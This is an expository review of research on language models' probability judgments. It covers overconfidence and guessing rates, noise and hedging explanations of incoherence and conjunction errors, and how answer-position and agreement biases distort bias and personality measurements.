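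Some evidence for real overconfidence does not depend on how a study scores the answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared a model's confidence in its own answer with its confidence in the same answer when it was presented as the user's. Six open models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers. The answer is equally correct in both conditions, so errors in the answer key, hard questions or luck cannot explain the difference. Presenting the model's answer as the user's also improved calibration by up to 26%.

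The age-at-death task from Michael and colleagues provides the best available comparison between models because its known probabilities allow scores that don't depend on luck. Most of the models also guessed about equally well, so their confidence can be compared without large differences in accuracy affecting the result. The gaps below follow from the published scores.

| Model | Score (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Gap | Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty |
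| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0 | 49.8 | −4.2 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4 | 57.2 | +2.8 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 59.8 | +5.3 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4 | 59.9 | +11.5 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.5 | 72.0 | +18.5 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0 | 79.8 | +26.8 | 1.00 |

A value near 1 in the last column means that a model's confidence did not respond to difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, for example, reported about 80% confidence whether its guess had to fall within one year or within twenty. A value near 0 means that confidence fell as much as it should. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 0.17, and the six others averaged 0.73. Stated confidence correlated with the true probability at 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others.

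These are real differences in how well models judge their own chances, and less capable models tend to do worse. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) also found that smaller models struggled to give meaningful estimates of uncertainty. This pattern is closer to the Dunning-Kruger explanation than anything in the two studies that claim the effect. However, capability doesn't predict the order of the models in the table very well. The larger Llama model was more overconfident than the smaller one, although it guessed better. Reasoning models may also do better because their extra calculation lets them estimate a probability instead of reporting a familiar round number. Their stated confidence was a multiple of 5% in 61% of reports, compared with 91% for the other models.

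### Whether weaker models guess more

Another way to compare models is to let them decline to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe Artificial Analysis's test of 6,000 difficult factual questions, in which the instructions tell the model that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. They define a "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

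This is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly that it got wrong instead of abstaining or giving a partly right answer, so it is effectively a guessing rate. The formula leaves out right answers, so the rate does not rise merely because a model knows less, as the overconfidence gap does. A model that gives a wrong answer whenever it doesn't know the right one has a rate of 100% whether its accuracy is 20% or 80%.

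Weaker models should guess more if they are less aware of what they don't know, but the 2025 results often showed the opposite. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly and had a guessing rate of 26%, while GPT-5 answered 39% correctly and had a guessing rate of 81%. Per 100 questions, Haiku gave about 22 wrong answers and GPT-5 about 49. Jackson and colleagues concluded that general capability does not reliably predict a low guessing rate.

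The figures from late 2026 show no consistent relationship either. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark that dropped questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at 68%. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it answered 22% of the questions wrongly. That implies a guessing rate of roughly two thirds. Gemini 4 Carbon had a lower accuracy, about 59% as implied by its net score of 54, but its guessing rate was only 11%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest guessing rate at 4%.

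Guessing can also change a lot with little change in accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate fell from 92% in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The gain in knowledge is probably too small to explain the drop in guessing, and a change in how OpenAI trained the model to handle uncertainty is a more plausible cause.

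However, a low guessing rate does not prove insight, because a model can reach one by refusing almost every question, including those it could have answered. On the version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* before the October update, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that always abstained would have had a net score of 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested.

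To separate insight from caution, an experimenter could ask every question twice, allowing the model to abstain only once. The forced answers would show which questions the model can answer. A model with insight would abstain on most of the questions it gets wrong when forced and on few of those it gets right, while a merely cautious model would abstain equally often on both. The guessing rate captures only part of this difference, so we can't tell from the figures whether weak models have less insight. But the figures are evidence against the simpler claim that weak models are generally the ones that guess instead of abstaining.

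### Data that would show a true effect

A convincing study would need to show that weaker models judge their answers worse for reasons other than lower accuracy. The most direct method is again to compare a weak and a strong model at equal accuracy, say 70% each on separate sets of questions. If both report 92% confidence on every answer, both have a gap of 22 points and neither has any insight into which answers are right. That would not be a Dunning-Kruger effect, although the weak model would look far more overconfident on a shared test. If the strong model instead reports 90% on its right answers and 60% on its wrong ones, its mean confidence is 81% and its gap is 11 points. It then has better insight than the weak model at equal accuracy, as the Dunning-Kruger explanation predicts.

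Two models could differ for many reasons, such as which company trained them. A study would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderately strong correlation of 0.5 between ability and insight, and more if many of the models are closely related. Researchers should also publish the raw replies and the share that their program could not read.

Even a clear correlation would not show that lack of skill causes lack of insight. Larger models may simply have had more training in reporting confidence. Researchers can test this better in language models than in people, because they can change a model's skill and keep everything else the same. The code-model researchers suggest a controlled comparison of training methods, and Kruger and Dunning's lesson on card puzzles is one possible design.

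A researcher could have a model answer questions about COBOL and judge each answer, then train one copy on COBOL and another on an equal amount of material about an unrelated language, with no mention of confidence in either set. Both copies would then judge the original answers, presented as someone else's so that neither copy favours its own work. If a lack of skill keeps the model from recognising its errors, the copy that learned COBOL should become better at identifying wrong answers while still accepting the right ones. If it only becomes more doubtful of every answer, or if the other copy improves just as much, the training changed the model's caution rather than its ability to recognise errors.

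## Separating noise from incoherence in probability judgments

Studies of self-assessment compare a judgment with a test score, while other experiments compare a respondent's judgments with each other. Suppose a language model gives rain tomorrow a probability of 40% and "rain and strong wind" 50%. These answers conflict whatever the weather turns out to be, because every day with rain and strong wind is a day with rain. Probability judgments are coherent if they are consistent with each other under the rules of probability, even if they are inaccurate.

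People's probability judgments are incoherent in regular ways. Random error can produce several of these patterns, including some that remain after averaging thousands of answers. Many psychologists concluded from the incoherence that people rely on rules of thumb instead of following probability theory.

### How misreading shifts the average

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, proposed what they call probability theory plus noise. In this model, a person estimates how often it rains by going through remembered days and counting the rainy ones. The memories are correct, but the person misreads each one with a small probability *d*, taking a rainy day for a dry one or the reverse. If the true proportion of rainy days is *p*, the average estimate is

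(1 − *d*) × *p* + *d* × (1 − *p*) = (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*

With a misreading probability of *d* = 0.1, an event with a true probability of 5% gets an average estimate of 14%, and one with 95% gets 86%. Occurrences and non-occurrences are equally likely to be misread, but a rare event has many more non-occurrences. Unlike regression to the mean, this shift does not depend on how a researcher selects cases, and averaging repeated answers to the same question does not remove it.

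Researchers test coherence with identities, which are sums of probabilities that must equal zero. For any events A and B, for example, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0. In the noise model, each term contributes (1 − 2*d*) times its true probability, plus *d* if its sign is positive or minus *d* if its sign is negative. The true probabilities cancel, which leaves

average value of the identity = *d* × (number of positive terms − number of negative terms)

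Suppose A has a probability of 30%, B has 50%, and both happen 20% of the time. With *d* = 0.1, the average estimates are 34% for A, 50% for B, 26% for both, 58% for at least one, 18% for A without B, and 34% for B without A.

| Identity | Surplus positive terms | Average with noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A + B − (A and B) − (A or B) | 0 | 34 + 50 − 26 − 58 = 0 |
| (A and B) + (A and not B) − A | 1 | 26 + 18 − 34 = 10 points, or *d* |
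| (A and B) + (A and not B) + (B and not A) − (A or B) | 2 | 26 + 18 + 34 − 58 = 20 points, or 2*d* |

The same arithmetic explains subadditivity, people's tendency to give the parts of an event a higher total probability than the whole. If an event splits into *n* separate parts, the estimates for the parts add up to (*n* − 1)*d* more than the estimate for the whole, on average. It also explains why people's estimates for an event and its opposite usually add up to about 100%, since noise raises one estimate by as much as it lowers the other on average.

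### Conjunction errors on single trials

Under the conjunction rule, "A and B" cannot be more probable than A alone. In some versions of a test by Tversky and Kahneman, more than 80% of people who read about Linda, a former student activist, ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to representativeness, meaning that people judged how well Linda's description fit each option instead of how probable the option was.

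In the noise model, average estimates always obey the conjunction rule because the formula keeps probabilities in their original order, but single estimates can break it. In the example above, the averages are 34% for A and 26% for both events. If each estimate varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 14 points, and the estimate for both events will exceed the estimate for A about 29% of the time. If B nearly always accompanies A, with true probabilities of 30% for A and 28% for both, this error rate rises to about 45%. Averaging 25 estimates of each probability cuts the 29% rate to about 0.2%.

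A study that counts conjunction errors therefore measures scatter as well as reasoning. Halving the scatter to 5 points would lower the rate from 29% to 13% even if the respondent understood probability no better. Recent language models break the conjunction rule fairly rarely. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports violation rates of 0% for Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026, cited in Jhang's 2026 paper *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*) found violations in 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments and 58.5% of people's. Without a measure of scatter, we can't tell from these rates whether one respondent reasons better than another.

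The noise model limits the error rate to 50%, because "A and B" is at most as probable as A, and when they are equally probable, noise is equally likely to make either estimate the higher one. Costello and Watts argue that rates above 80% come from confusing features of the Linda task, and that better-controlled experiments usually give 50% or less. Later versions of their model remove the limit by assuming that people misread combined events more often than single ones. With *d* = 0.1 for A and 0.2 for "A and B", true probabilities of 5% and 4% become average estimates of 14% and 22%, so "A and B" is rated more probable than A even on average. The added assumption lets the theory fit more data but makes it harder to refute.

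Some errors are too consistent to come from either kind of noise. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option in a decision, on a task like the Linda problem. Jev chose the right statement in all 500 replies to the original version and the wrong one in all 500 replies to an edited version. In the edited version, it gave the right answer a probability of only 2% to 3%, in both answer orders. These replies all concern a single scenario, so they are weak evidence of how often Jev makes such errors.

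### The evidence from people

Costello and Watts tested the model on 83 people who judged twelve pairs of weather events, such as "cloudy" and "cold". Participants made conjunction errors in 49% of cases, yet the balanced identity in the first row of the table averaged only 0.66 on a 100-point scale. If people estimated each probability by a separate rule of thumb, there would be no obvious reason for the errors to cancel.

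A second experiment, with 66 people and nine pairs of events, also tested the unbalanced identities. Identities with one surplus term had similar averages, and those with two surplus terms had averages about twice as large, as the model predicts.

The balanced identities fit less well. Two of them averaged −0.01 together, but −3.90 and +3.82 separately. If the 594 values behind each average are independent, its standard error is about 1.2 points, so both averages are about three standard errors from zero. A somewhat higher misreading rate for combined events could explain such deviations.

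Costello and Watts also estimated *d* for each person from the identities and found that it correlated with that person's rate of conjunction errors at 0.57. Part of this correlation is automatic. Three of the six identities they used contain the estimate for "A and B" minus the estimate for A alone or B alone, and a conjunction error occurs when that difference is positive. This is double dipping again, and estimating *d* from a separate set of questions would have avoided it.

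### Hedging instead of misreading

A respondent could produce the same averages without misreading anything. In the model proposed by Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, a person recalls or imagines *N* cases and counts the number *S* in which the event happens. Reporting *S*/*N* would be rash with few cases, since an event that happened in none of ten imagined cases is not impossible. The person therefore combines the count with a prior belief, as if they had also seen *B* cases in which the event happened and *B* in which it did not. The estimate is (*S* + *B*)/(*N* + 2*B*), and its average is

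*N*/(*N* + 2*B*) × *p* + *B*/(*N* + 2*B*)

This is the noise formula with *d* = *B*/(*N* + 2*B*). With *N* = 10 and *B* = 1, the shift is 1/12, or 8.3 percentage points. An event that happened in none of the ten cases is given a probability of 8.3%, and one that happened in all of them is given 91.7%. Identities with one surplus term average 8.3 points, and those with two average 16.7.

The hedge makes judgments less coherent on average but often more accurate. For an event with a true probability of 30%, the root mean squared error falls from 14.5 percentage points with the raw proportion to 12.5 with the hedge. For an event with a true probability of 2%, the error rises from 4.4 to 8.8.

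The two models treat conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost given that it is icy, differently. In the noise model, people divide one noisy count by another. In the Bayesian Sampler, they estimate a conditional probability directly and hedge it like any other estimate. If it is icy on 10% of days, frosty on 20% and both on 8%, then P(icy | frosty) × P(frosty) and P(frosty | icy) × P(icy) both equal 8%. The noise model predicts that people's average estimates will satisfy this equality. With *N* = 10 and *B* = 1, the Bayesian Sampler predicts 10.4% for the first product and 12.5% for the second.

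Zhu and colleagues gave 59 students questions about two pairs of closely related weather events. The noise model predicted that all eight averages for identities with conditional probabilities would be zero, but seven differed from zero. The Bayesian Sampler best explained the average answers of 40 students, and the noise model best explained those of 18. Comparisons of the full spread of answers were less clear and depended on how many imagined cases the researchers allowed. A noise model that treated conditional probabilities differently could also match the averages.

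### The first test on language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, applied these identities to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. They used 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics and society. For each pair, they asked for the probability of each event, of both together, of either one, and of each without the other. They ran every model at temperatures 0 and 1, with five repetitions at temperature 1.

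The deviations from zero followed the number of surplus terms in all four models, as they do in people. Larger models deviated less. When Zhu and Griffiths repeated a question, the answers varied most if their average was near 0.5 and least if it was near 0 or 1, as people's answers do.

These results could not show whether the models' answers resulted from misreading or hedging. The experiment included no conditional probabilities, and the two theories predict the same averages for all the other questions. The variance of the answers does not distinguish the theories either. The original noise model predicts the same variance for every event, so the peak near 0.5 is evidence against that version. But if people first draw a small sample of memories and then misread some of them, the noise model predicts a peak too. The limits of the scale can also contribute to a peak, because answers that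 average 2% have little room to vary.

Zhu and Griffiths acknowledged that their data did not distinguish between the theories. They preferred the Bayesian Sampler because predicting the next word can, under certain assumptions, be written as Bayesian inference about whatever process generated the text. The experiment did not test this analogy.

A model that always answers 0.5 also gives 0, 0.5 and 1 for identities with zero, one and two surplus terms. Zhu and Griffiths mention this case and point out that real answers vary. But the problem extends to any model whose answers average *k* × *p* + *c*, for any fixed *k* and *c*, because each identity then averages *c* times its number of surplus terms. Noise and Bayesian hedging both produce answers of this form, and so would a habit of choosing moderate numbers.

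Another check is to add up the probabilities of exhaustive possibilities. If exactly one of three statements is true, misreading or hedging toward 50% makes the three estimates add up to 1 + *d* instead of 1. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Jev's answers broke the addition rule by 0.141 for three possibilities and 0.064 for two, which fits this prediction. Jev also gave "X or Y" a probability 0.137 lower than the total for X and Y separately, and under the noise model this gap should equal *d* as well. But the probabilities that another model, Qwen3.8-27B, assigned to the word "yes" added up to only 0.71 on average for three possibilities. A pull toward 50% cannot bring the total below 1, but a pull toward any number below one third could, and so could a general bias against answering yes.

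### Measuring the noise and subtracting it

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, October 2026) used repeated wordings to separate unstable answers from consistently incoherent ones. It tested seven language models on the law of total probability, which says that an event's probability is the average of its probabilities under each possible state of affairs, weighted by how likely each state is.

In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. The prompt gives each source's track record and explains that careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. From this information, there is a 25.8% chance that one of the sources, a newspaper called the Gazette, is careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. Its overall chance of closing is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 ×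 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked for each probability in a separate call, so a model could not adjust one answer to fit another, and then calculated the residual:

*r* = log-odds of the direct answer − log-odds of the answer combined from the parts

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If a model's component probabilities combine to 30.7% but its direct answer is 35%, the residual *r*, which is the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the combined probability, is about +0.20. A perfectly coherent model would always have a residual of 0, even if its answers were wrong.

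The mean size of the residual cannot be negative, so noise alone makes it positive, just as chance gives a perfectly calibrated model some calibration error. Potash therefore asked a subset of questions in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". This gave 83 sets of three residuals. If *r̄* is the average of a set, the calculation is

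σ² = average, over the sets, of the variance of *r* across the three wordings

persistent part = √(average of *r̄*² − σ²/3)

The first line estimates the variance due to rewording. Averaging three wordings leaves a third of that variance in *r̄*, and the second line subtracts that third. If the value under the square root is negative, the persistent part is recorded as 0.

| Model | Mean residual (95% interval) | Rewording noise, σ | Persistent part (95% interval) |
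| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 (0.06–0.11) | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 (0.07–0.17) | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 (0.10–0.21) | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 (0.15–0.27) | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 (0.19–0.34) | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 (0.20–0.33) | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 (0.27–0.49) | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) |

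The mean residual averages the absolute residuals over 90 items, while the persistent part is a root mean square over the 83 sets. A few large errors raise a root mean square more than they raise an average of absolute values, so DeepSeek's persistent part can exceed its mean residual.

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same mean residual of 0.26, but their persistent parts are 0.11 and 0.28. The published figures imply that GLM's three-wording averages have a typical size of about 0.33, compared with 0.31 from rewording noise alone. Gemini's have a typical size of about 0.40, compared with 0.29 from noise. Most of GLM's incoherence is therefore instability that averaging over wordings would reduce, while much of Gemini's would remain.

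The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the two estimates suggest. GLM's interval includes 0 and Gemini's does not, but the intervals overlap between 0.10 and 0.25. Potash compared pairs of models only on the mean residual, which is equal for these two. The study provides good evidence that Gemini has some persistent incoherence, but much less evidence that it has more than GLM.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the two most coherent models. Their direct answers differed from their combined answers by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average, respectively. GPT's persistent part is small but distinguishable from zero, while the estimate for Opus is exactly zero. However, the interval for Opus extends to 0.14, well above the estimate for GPT, so these results don't show that Opus's persistent part is smaller. Opus's answers varied more with wording, so the same number of questions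 gives a less precise estimate.

Potash asked each wording only once and could not control the temperature of most of the models, so the noise figure mixes the effect of wording with variation between runs of the same prompt. The three wordings are also close synonyms, so an error that persists across all three might disappear in a very different version of the question.

### What the subtraction leaves behind

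Subtracting σ²/3 removes the scatter between wordings but not a pull toward 50%, which affects every wording alike and so stays in the persistent part. If a model hedged every answer as in the example with *N* = 10 and *B* = 1, its average answers for the textile plant would give a residual of about +0.04. The residual would be −0.23 for an item in which one state has a 90% probability and the event has a 10% chance in that state and a 90% chance in the other.

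Potash also found that the persistent residuals mostly varied from item to item, with little shared direction, and that the small average leans differed between models. Potash takes the lack of a common direction as a sign that the failures come from each model's training rather than from a shared heuristic. But uniform hedging also produces positive residuals on some items and negative ones on others, so its effects could look item-specific.

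Hedging is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the prompt stated every number and the task was a simple calculation, all seven models had mean residuals of at most 0.055. The largest residuals came from multi-part claims with evidence described in words, where Gemini reached 0.64 and Haiku 0.80, so any hedging would have to depend on the kind of question. Since every item has a known correct probability, an analyst could estimate the hedge separately for each kind of item and see how much of the persistent part it explains.

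The residual is useful even without an explanation, because a user can calculate it without knowing the truth. A large residual guarantees that at least one of the direct and combined answers is far from the truth. Within each model, larger residuals also went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62, though some of this is automatic because the direct answer is used to calculate both.

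### Asking for several estimates at once

If noise causes many of the errors, averaging several estimates should reduce them. An easy way to get several estimates is to ask for them in one reply. In a November 2026 study, Jhang asked for five estimates with a weight for each and took the weighted average. One question was whether Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol gave estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%. It had answered 2% when asked directly.

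Averaging five independent estimates would reduce scatter by 55%, but estimates written one after another in the same reply are not independent. If they correlate at 0.8, averaging them reduces scatter by only 8%. Even if averaging removed all the scatter, it would not correct any pull toward the middle of the scale.

Jhang preregistered 45 tests on several kinds of bias, and some of the tests compared the five-estimate format with a direct answer. Eleven tests confirmed an effect in some direction, but only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as important. In that test, the five-estimate format increased gpt-oss-120b's error by about 10 points when the model was told that an outcome had happened and then asked how likely it was. None of the tests confirmed that the format changed conjunction judgments.

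A follow-up with four other models tested the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them. On problems that required updating a probability in light of new evidence, the mean error was 5.1 points for a direct answer, 7.8 for several unweighted estimates and 10.5 for several weighted ones. Once a model had produced weighted estimates, the error differed by only about 0.05 points between using the weights and ignoring them, so the request itself made the estimates worse. A prompt to work through the arithmetic step by step reduced the error to 0.8 points, so calculation worked better than averaging on these problems.

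Jhang also compared asking about related statements in separate calls with asking about them together. In four model configurations, the probability of "A and B" minus that of its less likely part was 2.3 to 3.4 points higher with separate calls. Even with separate calls, "A and B" averaged below its less likely part in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the high-effort version of Gemini 3.8 Flash, so these two did not make conjunction errors on average. A model that sees both statements can apply the conjunction rule to make its answers consistent, so a joint question partly tests whether it can apply the rule. Separate calls test whether its judgments are consistent without that help, but the answers are also noisier.

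### Artifact or mechanism

Whether conjunction errors caused by noise are an artifact depends on what the researcher concludes from them. They are an artifact if the researcher takes them as evidence that a language model judges by representativeness. But a researcher who claims only that the model's stated probabilities contradict each other is right whatever the cause, and the contradictions will carry over into any program that combines those probabilities.

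In Costello and Watts's model, people judge probabilities by counting memories that they sometimes misread, so noise is part of the mechanism. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such noise may have survived evolution because it has the same effect as sensibly hedging a judgment. Neither idea applies directly to language models, since nobody has shown that they estimate probabilities by counting remembered or imagined cases. An experimenter can also turn off the randomness that comes from a language model's temperature setting, but sensitivity to wording is part of the model, and users will encounter it.

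Balanced identities are the best test for incoherence beyond noise, because any pull that affects all answers in the same linear way cancels out, whatever number it pulls toward. If each answer scatters by 10 points, a four-term identity scatters by 20, so an experiment with 100 independent pairs of events measures its average with a standard error of 2 points. An average of 8 points would then be hard to attribute to scatter or uniform hedging. The main alternative explanation would be that the model hedges more on combined events than on single ones. The experimenter can check this by asking for the probability of "A and B" and of its opposite, "not both", alongside events whose true probabilities are known.

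## Controlling for position, label and scale-end habits in answers

Hedging moves an answer toward the middle of the scale, whatever the event. Many language models also favour a particular answer position, letter or end of a rating scale, regardless of the question's content. An experimenter can easily mistake this habit, called response bias, for a preference or a personality trait.

Suppose an experimenter gives a model 100 scenarios with two options each, and always lists the option a biased person would choose as A. The model has no preference between the contents, but it picks A 70% of the time, so it makes the "biased" choice 20 points more often than the 50% expected by chance. With a standard error of 5 points, this looks like strong evidence of bias. If the experimenter had always listed the biased option as B, the same model would have chosen it 30% of the time and seemed to have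 the opposite bias.

Counterbalancing means presenting every order or labelling of the options equally often. If a model with no real preference makes the biased choice 70% of the time in one order and 30% in the other, asking every question in both orders gives an average of 50%. The apparent preference disappears, and the difference between the orders reveals the position habit. Random shuffling is less exact because one order may come up more often than the other. With 50 questions, this imbalance would typically move the model's score about 3 points from 50%.

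### How often the order decides the answer

Choosing one position 70% of the time is high for recent models but plausible. In a two-option task from *PerSo* (2026) with randomised option order, 12 of 15 models chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time. The other three chose the second option 60% to 65.5% of the time.

Order can affect a model's answers even when they split evenly between the letters. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) distinguishes the flip rate from the positional skew. The flip rate is the share of questions where the model's choice changes with the order. The positional skew is how unevenly the model's answers to those questions are spread across the letters. In this invented example, three models answer every question in both orders.

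| Model | Questions that flip | Share of A among answers to those questions | Share of A among all answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 40% | 75% | 60% |
| Y | 20% | 100% | 60% |
| Z | 40% | 50% | 50% |

If each question is asked twice with the options swapped, a model that chooses the same option both times answers A once and B once. A model that picks A 70% of the time must therefore change its choice on at least 40% of the questions. The share of A answers sets only a minimum, and the actual number of changes can be higher. Model Z shows no overall preference for a letter, yet the order decides its answer on 40% of the questions. Models X and Y pick A equally often, but X changes its choice on twice as many questions as Y.

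Ok and colleagues tested 41 open models on 12 sets of questions and found that more accurate models changed their answers less often when the options were reordered. These changes were most common where the model gave its two leading options similar probabilities. Knowledge tests are therefore a poor guide to how much order will matter in a bias experiment, where both options are often defensible.

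On knowledge tests, the order of the answer options now matters little for the best models, at least in English. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the right answer to each MMLU question to A, B, C and D in turn in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. When the prompt included five worked examples, the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B varied by 56.9 points between positions. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 2.2 to 8.1 points in English, depending on the prompt style, but by 20.8 points in Chinese. Position had almost no effect on DeepSeek-V3.2 when it reasoned at length before answering.

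A test of values has no right answers, so a position habit is harder to notice. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on scenarios with two defensible options each. A model's score is the share of its answers on one side of a value dimension, such as secular rather than sacred. An automatic classifier could identify the option on the scored side in 141 items, and that option came second in 129 of them (91.5%). The main experiment presented the options only in this order.

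If the same proportion held throughout the test, a model with no values would score 43% if it chose the second option 42% of the time, and 63% if it chose it 65.5% of the time. These are the extremes in *PerSo*, so position habits of a realistic size could separate two models by 20 points. Didenko and colleagues found that the models ranked similarly across topics, roles, languages and temperatures, but stable position habits would also produce a stable ranking. A pilot study found no substantial order effect, but its surviving records omit the sample size and the models. The researchers plan to repeat the test with the options reversed.

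### GPT-3.5 and the "correct answer" effect

In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) ran 14 psychology studies about 1,000 times each on a version of GPT-3.5. One study asked for the respondent's political orientation, with options running from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-3.5 chose the last option, strongly conservative, in 99.6% of runs. When the researchers reversed the list, it again chose the last option, which was now strongly liberal, in 99.3% of runs.

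The model's later answers in the same survey, which rated how relevant five kinds of moral concern are to deciding right and wrong, barely changed. The average ratings of the "liberal" and "conservative" runs differed by at most 0.19 points on any of the five, compared with 0.45 to 1.44 points between human liberals and conservatives.

Park and colleagues named this near-total agreement between runs the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered questions of opinion as if they had one right answer. They counted an answer as "correct" if the model gave it in at least 99% of runs. The effect prevented the planned analysis in six of the 14 studies. For example, they could not compare liberals with conservatives because the model never identified as liberal in the original order.

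They then reversed the options for nine of these uniform answers. For six of them, at least 90% of runs still gave the same answer, while for the other three, fewer than 90% did. Near-total agreement can therefore come from a firm preference for the content or from a habit of choosing a particular position, and repeating the same prompt 1,000 times cannot show which.

A fixed order can also hide a real effect. In another of the studies, the model chose between a kiss from a favourite film star and $50, with either a certain or a 1% chance of receiving its choice. When the kiss was listed first, the model chose it in every run under both conditions, so the odds seemed not to matter. When the cash was listed first, the model still chose the kiss in 100% of runs if the prize was certain, but in only 54% if the chance was 1%.

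Uniform answers also inflate standard effect sizes. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A 1-point difference gives a *d* of 0.67 if the standard deviation is 1.5, but a *d* of 10 if it is 0.1. People judged an expensive scarf to be a more generous gift than a cheap coat, with a *d* of 0.69 in the original experiment and 0.78 in a large replication, while GPT-3.5's *d* was 9.25.

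That figure does not mean that GPT-3.5's bias was twelve times as strong. The standard deviation in a human study reflects differences between people, but across runs of one prompt it depends on the temperature setting. At temperature 0 it would be close to zero, and *d* would be enormous or undefined. Odds ratios also fail when every run in both conditions makes the same choice, because they become 0/0.

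Experimenters should therefore report the difference in percentage points or scale points. To compare a model with people, they can divide the difference by the standard deviation among people. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) used this unit for personality tests. GPT-4's answers moved 1.20 human standard deviations toward the socially desirable end when it could infer that it was taking such a test.

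### Questionnaires whose items all point one way

Rating scales have the same weakness. Suppose a questionnaire measures risk-taking with ten statements, each rated from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), and agreement always counts as risk-seeking. If two models have no attitude to risk, but one tends to answer 4 and the other tends to answer 2, their average scores will still be about 4 and about 2.

Now suppose the researcher rewrites five of the statements so that agreement signals caution, and subtracts each answer to those five from 6 before averaging. The first model's scores on them become 2 and the second model's become 4. Both models average 3.0, the middle of the scale.

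Meyer and colleagues used this logic to measure trait and response bias separately. A forward-keyed statement is one where agreement indicates more of the trait, and a reverse-keyed statement is one where it indicates less. A trait moves the answers to the two kinds of statement in opposite directions, while response bias moves them in the same direction. If *F* is a respondent's average answer to the forward statements and *R* is the average answer to the reverse ones, then on a scale from 1 to 5

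trait = 3 + (*F* − *R*)/2

response bias = (*F* + *R*)/2 − 3

For example, a model that averages 4.0 on statements describing anxiety and 3.4 on statements describing calm has a trait score of 3.3, which is only slightly anxious, and a response bias of 0.7 points toward agreement.

The same idea shows why respondents differ from each other. If they differ mainly in the trait, those with a high *F* will have a low *R*, and the correlation between *F* and *R* will be negative. If they differ mainly in response bias, it will be positive. With enough statements to average out random error, and with trait and bias unrelated,

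share of variance due to response bias = (1 + correlation of *F* with *R*)/2

The correlations for five personality traits ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in the 56 models. Response bias therefore accounted for 9% to 16% of the differences between people, but 81% to 90% of the differences between models.

These shares describe differences between models, not the size of the bias in any one of them. If companies train their models toward similar personalities, the models will differ little in their traits, and even a modest response bias could explain most of the differences in their scores. The 81% to 90% shares are a concern for researchers who use a questionnaire to rank models, but those who want to know how far one model's score is off need to know that model's own bias.

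The bias was smaller in more capable models but did not disappear. Among the 46 open models, it fell only slightly as size increased (correlations between −0.14 and −0.25, not statistically significant). The ten proprietary models, which included Claude and GPT-5.4 models, were less biased. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few for a firm conclusion about the most capable systems, and half of the open models had at most about 7.5 billion parameters.

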